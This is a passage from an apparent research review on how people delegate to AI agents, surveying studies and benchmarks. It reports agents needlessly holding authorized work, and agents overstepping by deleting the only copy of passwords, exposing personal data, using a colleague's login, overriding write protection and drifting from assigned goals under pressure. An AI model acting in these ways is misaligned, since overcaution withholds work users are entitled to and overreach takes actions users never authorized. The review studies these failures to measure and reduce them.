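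However, the participants' choices had no consequences, because they stated a policy for a video they were never shown. They also did so moments after rating their trust, and people tend to keep two such answers consistent.

### Whether the trust is deserved

People can delegate in line with their trust even when that trust is poorly calibrated. If Marta trusts her assistant completely and leaves everything to it, her behavior fits her attitude. But if the assistant is often wrong, she trusts it and delegates to it too much.

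In a study by Chiatti and colleagues, participants assigned to see deliberately wrong answers had about one-sixth the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation, so they probably noticed at least some of the errors. Other participants saw an editable diagram of the people, objects and actions in the video alongside the answer. They were far more willing to delegate, but the diagram did not reliably make their delegation match their trust. This evidence is indirect, and the estimates are very imprecise because the groups were small and uneven. Still, it raises the possibility that showing an AI's workings makes people more confident without making them better judges.

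A 2025 experiment by He and colleagues studied trust calibration directly. The 248 participants used a language-model agent as a daily assistant for tasks ranging from booking flights to making online payments. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected trust, its calibration and how well the person and the agent performed together. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) highlights another finding, that users easily misjudge an agent whose plan seems plausible but contains subtle errors.

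Suppose Marta's assistant shows her a plan to buy a seat on the 8:05, pay with her usual card and send the ticket to her phone. She approves it without noticing that the seat is for Thursday, which is the wrong day. Her approval adds little protection because a quick reader would miss the error. If she also takes part in the purchase, she has another chance to notice the date on the payment page. This may be one reason why involvement during execution matters as well as the quality of the plan, though each extra step uses some of the time she hoped to save.

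### Actions that people wanted to approve first

Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech work with an agent, whereas participants in the tower and video studies judged prepared material. The agent, OpenClaw, is open source and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. They rated each of five tasks from 1 to 5.

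| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students were happy for the agent to search and recommend but wanted it to ask before sending an email, so a single setting for the agent's freedom would suit almost none of them. In written comments, all 20 pointed out that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

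Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for this reaction, when a user accepts the quality of an agent's work but regrets that it acted without approval. They describe the agent as having gone beyond what the students would have authorized. But the task was to write and send the email, and one student admitted telling the agent to do so, so sending it was within scope. The students wanted to approve the email first, but their request didn't mention this. An agent can therefore stay within its instructions and still act more freely than the user wanted. In this case, a simple remedy is for the user to ask for a draft first or for the agent to offer one.

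In the schedule task, the agent more clearly exceeded the request by saving a file that nobody had asked for, which surprised eight of the 20 students. Even so, their wish to be asked for approval in that task was low. One complained that the agent had not mentioned the extra file, which suggests that a notice may be enough for small, reversible additions.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. They cite the assignment check, which they designed as the highest-stakes task but which produced the least demand for approval. The comparison is not quite fair, because in that task the agent only identified the right file and did not submit it, so there was nothing to approve. Students also rated the email task least successful, and they may have wanted to see the email first because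 it was not very good. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once and that their design can't isolate the cause.

The study records how people react to an agent that takes real actions, although it used a test email account and invented documents. Students were told to use the agent for every task, so the study has no data on whether they would have chosen to delegate. Their written comments answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints.

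### What people say they would hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. They described 45 tasks from nine areas of life and gave each person one task from every area. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if the AI could do the whole task, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

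Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication (2.37) and learning (2.26). Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, and almost a third of the answers in that area were "none". Across all areas, people wanted the AI to do everything in 15% of cases and nothing in 16%.

People wanted more automation when they trusted the AI more. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.47 in desired automation, after the researchers adjusted for other answers and for differences between people and areas. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy was high for both personal finance and mental health, but it had no separate association with desired automation.

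These are correlations between answers from the same person, so they do not show that a more trustworthy agent would receive more work. The tower experiment is better evidence for that conclusion, because the researchers varied the robot's competence. The survey also shows that people care about more than competence. For example, someone who enjoys planning her own holidays may keep doing it however good the agent becomes.

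The survey and the student experiment seem to disagree about communication because they covered different questions. In 25% of the survey answers about communication, people wanted the AI to do everything, the highest share of any area, whereas the students almost unanimously wanted the agent to ask before it sent an email. Marta might want an assistant to write, address and send all her routine emails and still want to see each one before it goes out. Survey respondents were also told to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, while the students had just watched a real one do it moderately well. A developer who relied on the survey to justify sending emails without asking would probably annoy many users.

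In written answers, survey respondents described such mixed arrangements. About two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, almost half asked the AI to do the task itself, and a quarter asked for both. One person wanted the AI to find suitable appointment times but ask before confirming any of them. Wheeler and colleagues call the general preference "bounded autonomy". But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the human, so the label may overstate how many people had such limits in mind. The question didn't ask about approval, however, so others may have taken it for granted.

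Asking people what they would pay is a slightly stricter test of these wishes. The median answer was $10 for a one-time service and $5 a month for a subscription, and 29% of the one-time answers were zero. The amounts were still hypothetical, and one respondent offered $200,000.

### Permission as an untested variable

None of these studies randomly assigned permission to revise the goal. The Rome experiment randomized whether a visitor's first tour followed the request or departed from it, but no visitor granted or refused the robot permission to depart. In the tower experiment, the robot could take an extra step toward the participant's goal but could not replace that goal. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people work with a robot on a virtual military mission and varied the robot's transparency and the outcome. Their robot reached the delegated goal in an unexpected way,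 so it too changed only the means.

It is therefore unclear whether people dislike a revised goal because of the result or because nobody asked them. A researcher could test this by giving every visitor the same altered tour, but having a random half first agree that the robot may replace their favorite period. If those visitors were more satisfied with the robot, the difference would be due to permission alone. Answers in the pilot had a standard deviation of up to about 1.4 points, so detecting a half-point difference with 80% probability would take roughly 120 visitors in each group.

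Such an experiment would work better with a task other than choosing a museum tour, because for a visitor who wants to enjoy some paintings, satisfaction is nearly the same as success. Marta might be delighted with a cheap seat and a polite assistant on Wednesday and still miss her meeting on Friday. Neither study shows whether granting more freedom gets more goals achieved, because the students rated success themselves and the researchers in the tower experiment decided in advance whether the robot would succeed. With a task like Marta's, researchers could ask people how they felt about the agent and separately check whether they arrived on time.

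## Tests of whether language-model agents ask before acting

Pochampally built DelegationBench, a set of 156 short scenarios, to test how well an agent judges whether its instructions are enough to act on without asking. The students at Virginia Tech needed their agent to make this judgment, because they wanted it to ask before it sent an email but nobody had told it to.

### Four responses and 48 matched pairs

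Each scenario gives a model a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action, written as a command to a software tool. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse for another reason, such as harm. For example, an agent asked to archive "the final report" needs a fact if two files have that name. Even after it has found the right file, it needs permission before deleting it permanently.

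Of the 156 scenarios, 96 form matched pairs that differ in a single feature, with 12 pairs for each of four features. The features are scope (whether the user asked for this action or for something narrower), stakes (how serious a mistake would be), reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action), and visibility (whether other people will see the result). The other 60 scenarios are checks, for example on whether rewording a request changes the answer.

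In one reversibility pair, the earlier thumbnail example, the agent proposes to move the image to the trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other. Each model judges each version five times. If a model chooses to act all five times for the trash but only twice for permanent deletion, its act rate falls by 60 percentage points. Pochampally averages these changes over the 12 pairs for each feature, so a model that ignored reversibility would average about zero on the reversibility pairs, even if many of its answers were right.

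Three computer science students, working separately, and ten models from five families judged every scenario. At least two students chose the same response in 149 scenarios, and Pochampally uses those majority answers as a reference.

| Feature changed | Fall in act rate, range across models (points) | Fall in the annotators' majority answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Action no longer requested | 78 to 100 | 8 |
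| Higher stakes | 0 to 65 | 10 |
| Action irreversible | 17 to 63 | 10 |
| Others will see the result | −2 to 17 | 0 |

The models were much stricter about scope than the annotators. When a user asked only for a review of her calendar, the models almost never chose to move a meeting. In eight of the 12 cases where the action went beyond the request, a majority of the annotators would still have acted.

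Visibility had almost no effect on the models, and the annotators would have acted in both versions of every visibility pair. This is hard to reconcile with the Virginia Tech students' reaction, but the students had just watched an agent send an email, while the annotators only read descriptions.

The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because in 13 of those 24 pairs something else also changed, such as whether the task could succeed at all. Without those 13 pairs, the effect of stakes drops from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

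### Agreement with annotators who disagree

The models matched the annotators' majority answer 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. Always acting would have scored 46.3%, and always asking for permission 47.7%. The table shows six of the ten models. The last two columns cover 48 scenarios that the models both judged and carried out.

| Model | Agreement | Acted when annotators would not | Held back when annotators would act | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
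|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

The models held back needlessly at fairly similar rates. They differed much more in how often they acted when the annotators would have stopped.

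The annotators often disagreed. All three gave the same answer in 79 scenarios, two outvoted the third in 70, and all three differed in seven. Their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one annotator 53% of the time and with another 78%. The models ranked in nearly the same order whichever annotator's answers were used, but a score of 70% depends as much on who did the labeling as on the model.

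Some of this disagreement would probably remain with more annotators. Falcone and Castelfranchi base a delegate's entitlement on what both parties know the delegator has accepted, which an outsider cannot learn from a short scenario. One user may be happy for an assistant to move her meetings after a request for a review, while another would be furious, so no default setting can be right for both.

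Pochampally also shows that a crude rule can score well. The rule requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' act rates moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it might do badly on new ones. Still, the result shows that a high score doesn't prove a model noticed what mattered in a scenario.

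However, a model that responds to more pairs is not necessarily better. The annotators' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 pairs, so a model that copied them exactly would have looked less responsive than all ten models. In the stakes pairs, for example, a majority of annotators would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions and none of the high-stakes ones, so telling them apart would have improved a model's agreement little. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement with the annotators, even though its act rate did not change in any stakes pair.

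The format of the question also affects how often models act. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to the models in five formats that should be equivalent, including a reordered list of options and an open question. The largest change in a model's act rate ranged from 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. A developer who tested GPT-OSS-20B with one format could therefore badly misjudge how often it would act under another.

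### Judging an action and taking it

In a further test, the models received 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. They had to construct their own actions instead of judging a proposed one, but they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The drop matters because *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents that ask first exceed their authority less often.

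Models that asked for permission less often did not always act more often. On the 29 scenarios where Pochampally could compare the details of the actions, five of the ten models used the proposed tool less often than they had chosen to act when judging. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, chose to act 72% of the time when judging but used the tool 65% of the time. An agent that only has to review a calendar can report the conflicts and finish without considering an edit, so it has nothing to ask about. The same agent might sensibly answer "ask permission" if shown a proposed edit. Part of the drop in asking may therefore be harmless.

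That explanation does not work for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which chose to act in 46% of judgments but used the tool in 81% of attempts. The model that appeared most cautious in its judgments was among the least likely to check with its user. The models also did not generally choose milder actions that needed no permission. Two reviewers examined a sample of the tool calls, and one estimated that 94% of them did what the proposed action would have done, while the other estimated 96%.

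Other tests found similar gaps. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared three agent set-ups on the same 100 cases. They were right 95% to 99% of the time about whether a supplied action was permitted, but completed only 28% to 52% of the tasks correctly themselves. Some of those failures were unrelated to permission, because the agents also had to find the evidence and construct the action. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examined the cause more directly by altering models' internal states. The alterations strongly changed the models' verdicts on whether an action was safe, but had a much weaker effect on which action the models preferred. Training a model to give better verdicts may therefore do little to change its behavior.

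The form of an agent's question affects whether the answer helps. Pochampally replied to 227 questions with a plain yes. The agent then went ahead after 117 of the 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing and 65% of those that offered alternatives. If Marta's assistant asks whether to buy a ticket for the 7:35 or wait for a returned ticket, "yes" doesn't indicate which she wants, and she will have to answer again.

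### Stopping when the user has already authorized the work

An agent can also waste its user's time by stopping when it has all the permission it needs. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested for this with 106 workplace scenarios. The agent should proceed in 56 of them and hold in the other 50. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the authorized actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

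Some scenarios come in pairs based on real scandals. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, but a legal review has found the method used to calculate the debts unlawful. The agent held the notices in all 30 combinations. In the paired scenario, the agent has one notice to send to one person, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the debt and the procedure. The agent still held the notice in 24 of the 30 combinations.

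These models may not have been as unreasonable as the scores suggest. They had instructions to ask when an action was materially risky, with external, sensitive and costly actions among the examples. A debt notice is arguably all three, even when the paperwork is in order. Three human raters also disagreed with some of the official answers. When scored against the raters' majority answers, the models wrongly held even more often, 41.1% of the time, but the gap in accuracy between the scandals and their mirror images shrank from 35 points to about four. The models therefore still appear too cautious by the raters' answers, but those answers give little support to the idea that resemblance to a famous scandal causes the excess caution.

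The models in that test only gave verdicts, but *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out 4,000 tasks in simulated environments. The tasks come in groups of four that use the same tools and a similar workflow. One is ordinary work, one is openly harmful, one looks risky but is authorized, and one looks routine but is unauthorized. An agent that can do the ordinary task probably has the skill to do the risky-looking authorized one, so comparing the two helps separate needless caution from incompetence.

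GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 also blocked 99.5% but completed 58.7%, so a model can be as safe as GPT-5.5 on this measure without needlessly stopping as often. A version of Qwen with its safety training removed completed 90.2% of the authorized tasks but blocked only 66.4% of the unauthorized actions.

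Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to correct an agent's reasoning just before each action. With this addition, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking authorized tasks and still blocked 99.5% of the disguised harmful ones. However, its safety score over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

Agents also continue when they should stop, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain*. They built 263 pairs of tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differ by a small change that makes it wrong to continue, such as a missing detail or two records that disagree. The 17 models proceeded correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but stopped correctly in only 59.1% of those they should not have done. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at proceeding. Some agents recognized the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook,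 they cancelled first, then found no suitable replacement and told the user, who was left without a flight.

The same model can be too cautious on some tasks and not cautious enough on others. In AgentBoundary, GPT-5.5 left most of the authorized work that looked risky undone. In AgentAbstain, it failed to stop properly in about 40% of the pairs whose ordinary version it handled correctly. Making it more or less cautious would reduce one error but increase the other.

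A plausible explanation is that models react to how dangerous a task appears and overlook less obvious reasons to stop. About half of the AgentBoundary tasks concern cybercrime, for instance, whereas a mismatch between two records doesn't look dangerous. Alarming words alone don't seem to be enough to make models stop. In DelegationBench, Pochampally varied such words separately from the real consequences. The words changed the models' act rates by at most 10 points on average, while the consequences changed them by up to 94.

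### What explicit rules can fix

Models did far better when they had written limits. Pochampally gave three of them 96 new cases with a short policy and all the relevant facts. One policy allowed the agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. The models' accuracy was 97.3% to 100%, with equal weight given to the cases that called for acting and those that called for asking. Their six wrong decisions were all needless questions rather than unauthorized actions. They also made every decision correctly at 17 points adapted from an existing test of retail agents, where the policy required the customer's confirmation.

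So the models' trouble with ambiguous requests does not come from a general inability to follow rules about permission. Someone like Marta would benefit from replacing "use your judgment" with conditions the assistant can check, such as a latest arrival time and an 80-euro price limit, and having it ask about anything else. This also avoids the disagreement among annotators, because she sets the limit herself.

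Pochampally's improvement, however, comes from comparing different cases, not from adding rules to the original ambiguous scenarios. The new cases also involved one decision at a time, with a short rule in plain view. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to office work, with 65 tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations, using Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in only 36.2% of attempts. Some agents ran a required check and then acted against its result.

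Small error rates may account for much of this, because the tasks had 12.7 requirements on average. If the requirements were independent, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would complete about 35% of tasks without a mistake, and one that met each 97.3% of the time would complete only about 71%. An agent can therefore apply each rule very reliably and still break at least one in most long tasks.

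Agents can also read a rule and not apply it. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange care for patients, the agents opened the guidance on consent in 76% of runs but still often broke it, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. In very long sessions, the rule may disappear, because software often condenses the earlier part of a session to save space. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that this condensing raised violations of a ban on emailing outsiders by 62 percentage points. The loss mainly affected rules specific to an organization, which a model has no other reason to follow. Marta's 80-euro limit is that kind of rule, so it would be safer to have the payment software enforce it than to rely on the assistant's memory.

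People must also be willing to set limits that settle whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed each action individually.

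The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. The participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Yan's categories were broad and didn't allow conditions such as a price limit, so the study doesn't show whether the more specific kind of rule that the models followed so well would protect people better.

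## Tests of whether language-model agents exceed or change the task

Qu and colleagues tested four coding products on their example of the untidy folder, which holds the only copy of some production passwords. Three deleted the passwords. The researchers recorded what the agents chose to do, whereas DelegationBench mostly tests how models judge a proposed action.

### Coding agents that do more than the user asked

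Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach. They tested 15 combinations of a language model and a product that lets the model run commands and edit files (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI or OpenHands), for about 7,500 runs in total. Every request is harmless and can be fulfilled without going out of scope. The researchers used fixed rules to search the record of each run for actions that the request did not authorize.

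How often agents overstepped depended heavily on the kind of violation a scenario was designed to test. In one repeat of the test with Claude Code, the agent exposed personal data in 60% of the scenarios that tested for it, changed configuration files beyond the request in 45%, and weakened a safeguard in 37%. It never tried to gain administrator rights or to install something that would keep running after the task. Each figure comes from only 10 to 30 scenarios. When people reviewed 50 runs, they confirmed only 19 of the 25 violations that the rules had flagged and found none in the other runs, so the true rates may be about a quarter lower.

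In a separate test, Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code twice, once with a passage stating what the user had consented to and once without it.

| Model | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning to test designers, because a test whose prompt lists the limits can't show whether an agent can work them out for itself. For someone like Marta, the same result suggests that a few sentences about what is off limits could prevent most overreach.

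The larger set of 500 scenarios supports that advice much less. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios that stated no limit and 11.8% of those that stated one explicitly. With fewer than 170 scenarios in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 2.6 points. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios in the smaller set by hand and describe them as especially sensitive to wording, while the larger set also varied four other features. The smaller test was also unstable. When it was repeated for MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without a stated limit fell from 21.1% to 6.6%. Stating the limit probably helps, but these results do not show by how much.

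### Whether a more restrained product oversteps less

The closest these tests come to varying an agent's autonomy is running the same model on the same tasks in different products. Qu and colleagues describe one of their four products, OpenHands, as asking before it continues, and the other three as permissive. Across the three models that ran in all four, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in the permissive products and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, so its restraint apparently did not reduce task completion.

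The difference may not come from the products' policies on asking for permission, so it is not strong evidence that narrower freedom prevents overreach. The researchers switched off the confirmation prompts in every product, including OpenHands, before they ran the tests, so a user refusing permission could not have held OpenHands back. The products also differ in their built-in instructions and tools, and OpenHands had ten minutes for each run while the others had five.

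The researchers excluded OpenHands runs that reached the time limit. This may have raised OpenHands' completion rate, but it cannot explain its low rate of overeager runs. With GLM-4.6, 12 runs timed out, and even if all 12 had been overeager, the rate would have been 6.8%, about half of Claude Code's 12.8%.

A follow-up study casts more doubt on the explanation. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four products with five models and found overeager behavior in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. OpenHands, the most restrained product in the earlier study, was the least restrained in this one. The table gives the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model version that ran in all four products in both studies.

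| Product running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | First study | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The two studies measure somewhat different things. *SNARE* also flags any run that leaves a file added or deleted, even if the user would have accepted the change. A product that routinely left a page of notes behind would be repeatedly flagged as overeager. *SNARE* also adds small pressures to the scenarios and devotes part of its testing to the kinds that have already triggered the most overreach. Qu and colleagues therefore describe their figures as rates at which they could elicit the behavior, which are probably higher than the rates in ordinary use.

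The choice of product matters, since it accounted for 56% of the explained variation in *SNARE*, compared with 21% for the model and 23% for particular pairings of the two. But because the ranking reverses between two studies by overlapping teams, it can't show that asking for permission keeps agents in scope. To test that, researchers would have to run one product with its confirmation prompts on in half the runs and off in the other half, with someone there to answer them.

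### Exceeding authority in everyday tasks

AuthorizationBench, the benchmark in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, extends beyond coding to areas such as travel, health care and law. Its designers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded a user's instruction and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions exceed it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal that goes beyond the request.

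The test covered 6,864 runs of four models, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of those that completed the task. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure from a workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps before it finished.

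More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). Agents also did not become reliably more careful when more was at stake. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would do direct harm, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a gap that chance could explain.

A further 87 pairs compared malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings with the ordinary pressures of a task. Agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with planted instructions. One possible reason for the difference is that developers have trained models to resist planted instructions, which look suspicious. Software that screens for attacks would do little to stop agents from exceeding their authority under ordinary pressures.

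Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may help keep agents in scope, but the agents decided for themselves when to ask. An obvious task boundary may lead an agent both to ask and to hold back, even if asking has no effect. The statistical adjustment covered the model, software, effort and subject area, but not how obvious each task's boundary was.

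The designers modeled every task on a case in which an agent had already gone too far, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) selects even more strongly for overstepping, keeping a scenario only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Such tests are useful for comparing agents, but they can't show how often agents overstep on typical requests.

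### Continuing real coding sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, built their tests from 100 real coding sessions in a public collection. They cut each session off partway through and had the model under test take over as the coding agent, while a language model played the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges. A separate judge found these continuations about as realistic as the original sessions and clearly more realistic than scenarios built from scratch. The agent voiced suspicion that it might be in a test in only five of the 900 audits.

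The audits covered three models and three situations. On a general scale of overreach from 1 to 10, the models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. But the results varied very widely between situations.

| Situation | What counted as overreach | Rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Changing any file | 6–31% |
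| The user's login fails and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The file that the agent needs is write-protected | Overriding the protection | 87–94% |

The same models therefore went from hardly ever overstepping to almost always overstepping. A model's overall rate of overstepping depends mostly on which situations the researchers included, which may also help explain why Qu and colleagues' two studies disagree.

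Kimi K3 had the highest rate in the first row. In one audit, a user asked why the program handled a failure silently, and Kimi K3 edited three files in response. The judge counted every edit as overreach, but a human reviewer did not count changes to comments and documentation. By the reviewer's standard, only about 55% of the flagged audits would have counted. The rates in the second row are probably too low, because in some audits the agent never had a realistic chance to find the colleague's login in the simulated session.

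The third row is the most ambiguous, because an agent may mistake write protection for a fault it should fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a one-sentence written project rule that agents must not edit protected files or change their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped overriding the protection, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. So nearly all of this overreach by the first two models came from the missing instruction, but some of Kimi K3's had another cause. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with underspecified tasks, agents likewise complied less when constraints were unclear, and they seldom asked what the constraints were.

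### Goal drift

In all of these tests, the agent that oversteps is still trying to do what the user asked. Researchers use "goal drift" for a different failure, in which an agent moves away from its assigned goal over time. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the experiment that much of the later work builds on. In it, a language model manages a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives first, assigns it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The agent then receives news stories and emails from the fund's stakeholders and staff that pressure it to pursue profits instead, but it is never directly instructed to change its goal.

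Each stock serves one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases reveal which goal it is pursuing. The drift score is

drift = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_e is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, and φ_b is the share it invests that way without any pressure. If the pressure lowers the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. If the share rises, the score is zero.

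When the prompt simply stated profit as the goal and the emails urged lower emissions, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the goals reversed, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example toward pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. Drift nearly disappeared once the prompt also called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other completely.

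This pattern leaves some doubt about how much of the original behavior was a failure. A human manager who kept getting such emails from the fund's own stakeholders might reasonably conclude that the stakeholders' goals had changed. The score counts any such response as drift, whether the agent lost track of its goal or reasonably guessed that the people it works for had changed theirs.

A second version of the experiment removes much of this ambiguity. The system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. The agents drifted more when this temporary phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, some after 64 steps. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. Similarly,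 an assistant that Marta had told to book the cheapest trains during a spending freeze might leave those bookings in place after the freeze ended.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift by replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Agents drifted much less, so the length of the record was not the main problem. When the researchers instead kept the phase but replaced the agent's own messages and actions with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense examples. They conclude that agents tend to continue patterns in their earlier behavior, but they call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

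### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models drift much less under the original pressures. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the trading simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. It measured drift by the agent's holdings at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of zero.

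Resistance to drift often failed when a model took over a fund from a weaker agent. After GPT-4o mini had managed the fund for 30 steps and drifted, several of the newer models continued in the wrong direction. Others identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. A delegate with realization autonomy may pass unfinished work to another agent, and this result suggests that the record should be checked before it is passed on too. A short restatement of the goal might be safer, although Menon and colleagues did not test this.

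The researchers also tested the opposite problem, an agent that keeps its goal after the delegator has dropped it. After 15 of a run's 25 steps, they edited the original system prompt to change the goal from making a profit to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, those two had not properly adopted the delegator's goal. However, the researchers did not announce the change, as a user normally would, so the agents may not have noticed it.

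In another test, a user's message contradicted the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. Whether departing from the system prompt counts as drift depends on who had the authority to change the goal. In the trading simulation, that authority is set by definition. In Marta's case, her employer might write the standing instructions and she might write the messages, and each could reasonably expect to decide some things.

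Coding agents also drift from the constraints in their system prompts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that they violate some constraints much more readily than others. It identifies three likely factors: how well a constraint fits the model's existing values, pressure from the environment, and the context that accumulates as the agent works.

Long tasks do not seem to cause much drift by themselves. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours and about a thousand calls to the model, while the software repeatedly condensed the earlier record. Between 96% and 100% of their work still served the game the user had requested, and on the largest projects the figure stayed at 94% or above. Such projects give agents little reason to pursue a different goal, so the result shows that the agents remembered the goal but not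 that they would resist pressure to change it.

### Telling drift from revision

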